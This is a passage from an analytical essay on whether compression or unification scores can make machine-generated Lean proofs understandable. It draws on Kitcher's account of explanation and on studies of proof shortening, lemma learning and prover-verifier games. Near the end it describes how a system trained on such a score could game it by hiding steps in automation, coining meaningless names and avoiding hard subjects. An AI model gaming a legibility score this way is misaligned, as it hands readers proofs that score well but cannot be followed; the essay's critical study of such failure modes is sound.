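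We know about readers only from a few mathematicians' reactions to the manuscripts. In an article republished in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, a mathematician at Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among OpenAI's results. The colleague could make so little sense of the paper that he would have thrown it away if he had been reading it as a journal editor. Infobae quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of the texts AI garbage. It also quotes Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, who found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

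These complaints are about manuscripts, while the low compression scores are for Lean proofs. One doesn't necessarily explain the other, because a manuscript can be unreadable for leaving out definitions or motivation, which wouldn't affect the size of a proof term. To test whether the scores predict anything about readers, experimenters would have to give readers a text that follows the Lean proof closely, since the Navier–Stokes case shows that OpenAI's own manuscripts don't always do so.

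## Unification as a target for machine-generated results

A developer who wants a system to produce understandable results usually needs people to rate them, or a second model trained to predict those ratings. Both are expensive, and someone can rate a proof as clear without having understood it. A computer could calculate a unification score from the derivations alone, without ratings or a model of how human minds work.

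Developers have a reason to want such a score. When they train systems to prove theorems in Lean, they usually reward only correctness, so nothing discourages long proofs. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) cites one system's Lean proof of the first problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof has 4,357 lines and is 16 times as long as the informal proof. A legibility target is a score that a system is meant to raise so that people can understand its output.

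### A target that a computer could calculate

Suppose we have a library K of accepted definitions and theorems, and a list of new results to prove. The system may add definitions and lemmas of its own, D, and must give proofs, P, that the checker accepts. Its target is to minimize

L(D) + L(P | K, D)

The first term is the length of the new definitions and lemmas, including the lemmas' own proofs. The second is the length of the new results' proofs, which can cite anything in K or D. We have to fix the list of results in advance so that the system can't lower the total by leaving out the hardest ones.

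*Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) uses a similar quantity to choose lemmas. A lemma's save-value is how much longer the whole collection of proofs would be if we deleted the lemma and wrote out its proof wherever it is used. The paper's hypothesis is that lemmas are valuable if they greatly compress a large set of proofs.

We can score a small example by hand. Take three formulas:

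- 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2
- 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1)
- 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n²

One set of proofs uses a single general lemma, which I will call the difference lemma: if F(0) = 0 and F(k) − F(k − 1) = f(k) for every k from 1 to n, then f(1) + … + f(n) = F(n). To prove the third formula, we set f(k) = 2k − 1 and F(k) = k², then check that 0² = 0 and k² − (k − 1)² = 2k − 1.

The other set uses familiar facts about sums. If we write 1 + 2 + … + n forwards, then backwards underneath, each of the n columns adds to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1). The second formula is double the first, and the third is the second minus n.

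We count one symbol for each citation of a lemma or earlier result, each expression that fills a blank, and each algebra check. We assume that K already contains the familiar facts but not the difference lemma, which takes 9 symbols to state and prove.

| | Difference lemma | Familiar facts |
|---|---|---|
| New lemma | 9 | 0 |
| First formula | 5 | 9 |
| Second formula | 5 | 5 |
| Third formula | 5 | 7 |
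| Total | 24 | 21 |

(The 9 symbols for the first formula on the right are 2 for reversing the sum, 3 for adding the two sums term by term, 2 for adding up a constant, and 2 for algebra.)

The familiar proofs of the first three formulas are shorter in total, but adding a fourth formula, 1 + 4 + … + (3n − 2) = n(3n − 1)/2, reverses the ranking. Its proof takes 5 symbols with the difference lemma and 9 by writing the sum forwards and backwards, so the totals become 29 with the lemma and 30 with the familiar proofs, even though the readers and the first three proofs are unchanged.

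It isn't clear which set is easier to understand. The columns show where n(n + 1)/2 comes from, whereas we can't use the difference lemma until we have a formula to test. But the difference lemma shows what all four results have in common, and a reader who knows calculus may recognize the relation between derivatives and integrals in it. The target doesn't account for who the reader is.

The choice of K matters a lot, however. If K contained the difference lemma, the general proofs would win even with three formulas, by 15 to 21. A developer could therefore aim at beginners by leaving what they don't know out of K. That seems sensible, but someone would have to find out what beginners know, as with Schurz and Lambert's score.

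### Certificates and predictors

A computer can also produce a new kind of spurious unification:

1. The checker accepted certificate c for theorem T.
2. If the checker accepts a certificate for a theorem, the theorem is true.
3. Therefore, T.

This one pattern yields every theorem that anyone has formally proved, but a reader learns nothing about why any of them is true.

Stringency does not exclude this pattern, because the checker rejects nearly every pairing of a certificate with a theorem, so the pattern has far fewer instances than "α, therefore α". Kitcher's rule about idle vocabulary does exclude it, because the last line is a single blank. But if we change that line to "T is a truth of arithmetic", the pattern passes, as the pattern about the moon did. "Accepted by the checker" also seems projectable, since the checker's past reliability is a reason to trust it next time.

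Kitcher's best reply is probably his principle of simplifying derivations. If we have c, we can derive T by following the steps in c, which makes the two premises about the checker redundant.

The target excludes the pattern too, as long as we count the certificates. If 50 theorems have certificates of 200 symbols each, the certificates take 10,000 symbols, so mentioning the checker doesn't make the total any shorter. But it is easy to leave certificates out by accident. In Lean source, for example, a call to an automated tactic adds little length because the certificate appears only in the proof term. Measuring proof terms is better, although some Lean proofs have the kernel run a calculation whose steps never appear in the term.

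Predictions from a neural network are harder to exclude:

1. The network predicts y for x.
2. The network's predictions are correct.
3. Therefore, the answer for x is y.

If the network is sometimes wrong, Kitcher can reject the second premise. But the network may have been right in every case anyone has checked. The pattern is also stringent, because it allows only one y for each x. The principle of simplification doesn't help when the network gives no proof that could replace the pattern.

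The description length of an account includes the network itself. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each takes 16 million bits. If each correct prediction saves 10 bits, the network shortens the total only after 1.6 million correct predictions, so this measure excludes the network only when there are few data. If somebody has already put the network in K, its weights add nothing to the total, and even one correct prediction can shorten it.

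Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such outputs "explanationless predictions" and compare them to an oracle's prophecies. We may have good reason to believe a prediction, such as the network's track record, but that reason has nothing to do with the prediction's content. The same is true of a certificate that nobody reads. Both give us grounds for belief without understanding, as Friedman's barometer does.

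### Names that mean nothing to a reader

Even if we count every certificate, a system can lower the total by naming common fragments that aren't about anything in particular, such as a routine sequence that unfolds a definition, swaps two terms and rewrites the result. By Gromov and Evdokimov's formula, naming a 6-symbol fragment that occurs 200 times saves 199 × 5 − 2 = 993 symbols. Naming a 30-symbol lemma that occurs 10 times saves only 9 × 29 − 2 = 259, even if the lemma contains the main idea.

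A long list of such names would have the same problem as a zip file. If a system names a thousand fragments and each name saves 3 symbols, the total falls by 3,000, but a reader has to learn a thousand new names. We could add a penalty of 5 symbols per name, and then none of these names would be worth adding. But the right penalty depends on how hard people find it to learn a name, so we would have to study readers to set it.

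*Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (2025) applies a compression program to proofs that people had already organized, from 18 topics in the Metamath library. The program shortened the proofs further, partly by adding many rarely used lemmas, but in every topic it also found some heavily used lemmas, which the paper suggests might be worth adding to the library. *Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* (2025) uses compression to find reusable commands instead of lemmas, and tests this on 918 proofs in the language Rocq. Compression can evidently suggest useful lemmas and commands, but someone still has to decide which of them are meaningful.

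### Systems that shorten proofs

Gu and colleagues trained a language model to shorten Lean proofs, starting from about 145,000 machine-written ones. In one method, the model proposes four shorter versions of each proof, then trains on those that Lean accepts and that are at least 20% shorter than the original. In the other, the reward is the proportion of the proof that the model removes, if Lean accepts the result.

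One way to shorten a proof as far as possible is to sample many versions, keep the shortest valid one, and repeat the process on that version. This shortened proofs by an average of 87% on miniF2F, a collection of school and competition problems, and by 57% on harder problems from the Putnam competition. The miniF2F figure is the average of each proof's percentage reduction, while the mean length fell by 78%, from 334 tokens to 75. The method also shortened each of four Olympiad proofs by about half.

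One example suggests what a reader might lose. The problem gives three equations,

3a + b + c = −3
a + 3b + c = 9
a + b + 3c = 19

and asks for a proof that abc = −56. The original proof has 214 tokens. It subtracts equations to get b = a + 6 and c = a + 11, finds that a = −4, b = 2 and c = 7, and multiplies them. The shortened proof has 11 tokens. It states that a = −4, and automated tactics do everything else. The original is repetitive, but a student could learn from it how to solve the equations. The short version never even mentions the values of b and c.

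Some of the short proofs also replace reasoning with brute force. In one original proof, a quick arithmetic check disposed of 69 of 71 cases. The shorter version dropped the check and searched all 71, which made it much slower. When Gu and colleagues minimized a measure of running time instead, the slow proofs disappeared and the results were still much shorter than the originals. But a fast proof can rely on automation as much as a short one.

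Gu and colleagues say that long proofs are hard for people to understand, but they did not test readers in their experiments. They did test another model, which solved about 2% more miniF2F problems when trained on the shortened proofs than when trained on the originals.

### Systems that learn lemmas

Reusable lemmas are closer to what Friedman and Kitcher meant by unification than short proofs are. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that alternates between two stages. In the "wake" stage, it tries to prove a set of training theorems and breaks the difficult ones into smaller claims. In the "sleep" stage, it groups similar claims, proposes a general lemma for each group, and discards lemmas that are rarely used. It keeps fewer than 100 lemmas for each area of mathematics.

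An earlier system, LEGO-Prover, was also supposed to build a library of reusable lemmas. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) found no lemma reused word for word and only one reused by name in 189 successful proofs. The lemmas seem to have been too specific to help with other problems.

DreamProver does better. On average, 58% of its lemmas were used in proofs of new theorems, and 71% of the theorems it proved used at least one. It also proved more theorems than Hilbert, a system that breaks problems down but doesn't keep lemmas, and its proofs were about 50% shorter on average.

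Lemma reuse differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. In inequalities, the system used 35 lemmas a total of 93 times. In number theory, it used 29 lemmas only 37 times, so it used at least 21 of them exactly once. By our target, those 21 weren't worth stating, though they might become worthwhile if the system proved more theorems.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the grouping step, the library grew too large, and the number of inequalities the system proved fell from 76 to 53, slightly below the 55 it proved with no library at all. The figures of 76 and 53 are for a version that builds the library in a single pass. The full system proved 104. So too many lemmas can hinder even a machine. Zhang and colleagues treat length as a proxy for quality because people generally find shorter, more structured proofs more readable, but they did not ask any readers to judge the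 proofs.

### Training with a reader or a verifier

The main alternative is to include a reader in the training. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) calls a prover checkable if some verifier accepts all of the prover's correct solutions and rejects wrong answers from any source.

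Cem Anil and colleagues proposed these games in 2021, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues applied them to school mathematics problems in 2024. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Kirchner's group found that the training also made solutions easier for people to check in a limited time. But the prover got about 60% of the answers right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner's group called this loss the legibility tax.

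Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They first train a solver to get answers right, then train a translator to rewrite its solutions without changing the answers. The translator sometimes has to argue for a wrong answer instead, so that the verifier learns to catch convincing mistakes. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and its translated solutions 56.9%. A prover trained by a method similar to the older one got 22.3%. Kim and Lee say this prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

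The study did not test whether people found the translations easier to follow. The translations generally got shorter and more structured as training went on, although length was not part of the reward. This is weak evidence that training with a verifier favors shorter translations, as a length target would, at least for school mathematics.

A verifier has a clear advantage over a structural score because we can choose one with roughly the abilities of the intended readers, and the 2024 result is some evidence that the benefits carry over to people. But the target then depends on the verifier we choose, so it is no longer audience-independent. Being able to check a solution is also not the same as understanding it. Lean can already check every proof written for it and, barring bugs, doesn't accept wrong ones. If Lean were the verifier, a proof consisting entirely of certificates would get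 a perfect score.

### Subjects without a compact pattern

A poor score may also reflect the system being studied rather than a flaw in the explanation. Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that explanations are less unified when a system's behaviour depends heavily on its surroundings. Most generalizations hold only under certain background conditions. These conditions change more in biology than in physics, so each biological generalization covers fewer cases. Different conditions may also produce different phenomena, which may need different argument patterns.

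For example, some ants forage continuously on cool days but take a break in the middle of hot ones. Suppose we have records of 40 days, stating a pattern takes 30 symbols, and applying a pattern to a day takes 2. If the ants behaved the same way every day, the account would take 30 + 80 = 110 symbols. With separate patterns for cool and hot days, it takes 60 + 80 = 140. The second account is longer because the ants' behaviour is more complicated, not because anyone has explained it badly.

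But this example also shows that sensitivity to context doesn't always require more patterns. The ants take a break to avoid the midday heat, so a single pattern with a blank for the temperature could cover both kinds of day. Geneticists did something similar when they replaced the ½ in Mendel's pattern with a blank. Context reduces unification much more when we can't find a general rule for its effects. Stein and Raidl say only that context-sensitive phenomena plausibly need more patterns, which seems about right.

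Stein and Raidl apply the argument to the training of neural networks, which depends on the training examples and sometimes on their order. Researchers would have to test whether an explanation of how one network learns still works when the data change. Stein and Raidl know of no such studies, so they leave open whether this dependence makes explanations of training less unified.

We should therefore compare an account with the best available account of the same facts, not with accounts of easier subjects. Realized compression makes this comparison for repetition within a proof. But a poor score may still mean only that our search missed a shorter account.

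### Filter, training objective or diagnostic

How serious these problems are depends on how we use the score. We could generate several proofs of the same theorem and keep the one with the best score. The proofs all share a subject, so its complexity doesn't affect which one we keep. But if we discarded every result below a fixed score, we would lose correct explanations in the subjects that need the most patterns.

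A filter can also favour proofs that hide their steps in automation, and the risk grows with the number of candidates. Before Gu and colleagues trained their model to shorten proofs, a single attempt shortened miniF2F proofs by an average of 17.6%, while keeping the shortest of 32 attempts shortened them by 56.2%. So filtering enough candidates can have much the same effect as training.

If we use the score as a training objective, all the objections apply. The system can learn to call automation wherever the certificates don't count, to name fragments that mean nothing to anyone and, if it can choose its own problems, to avoid subjects with many exceptions. Aksenov and colleagues want AI agents to "stay where compression is possible", which may be good advice for finding mathematics that people will value. But a biologist who followed it might never study the ants on hot days. We can reduce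 these risks by fixing the problems, counting certificates and limiting the number of new names, but we would still need readers to check whether the limits were right.

The score is safest as a diagnostic that we report but don't use to select or reward proofs. The subject and the choice of K can still mislead us, but the system has no incentive to exploit the score's weaknesses. Aryal points out that people who build provers already calculate many of the quantities in his study, such as proof size and the number of redundant steps, as targets for improvement, while he uses them to measure proofs. If OpenAI trained its next model to raise realized compression, a high figure would show that the training had worked but would be much weaker evidence that the proofs were well organized in any other respect.
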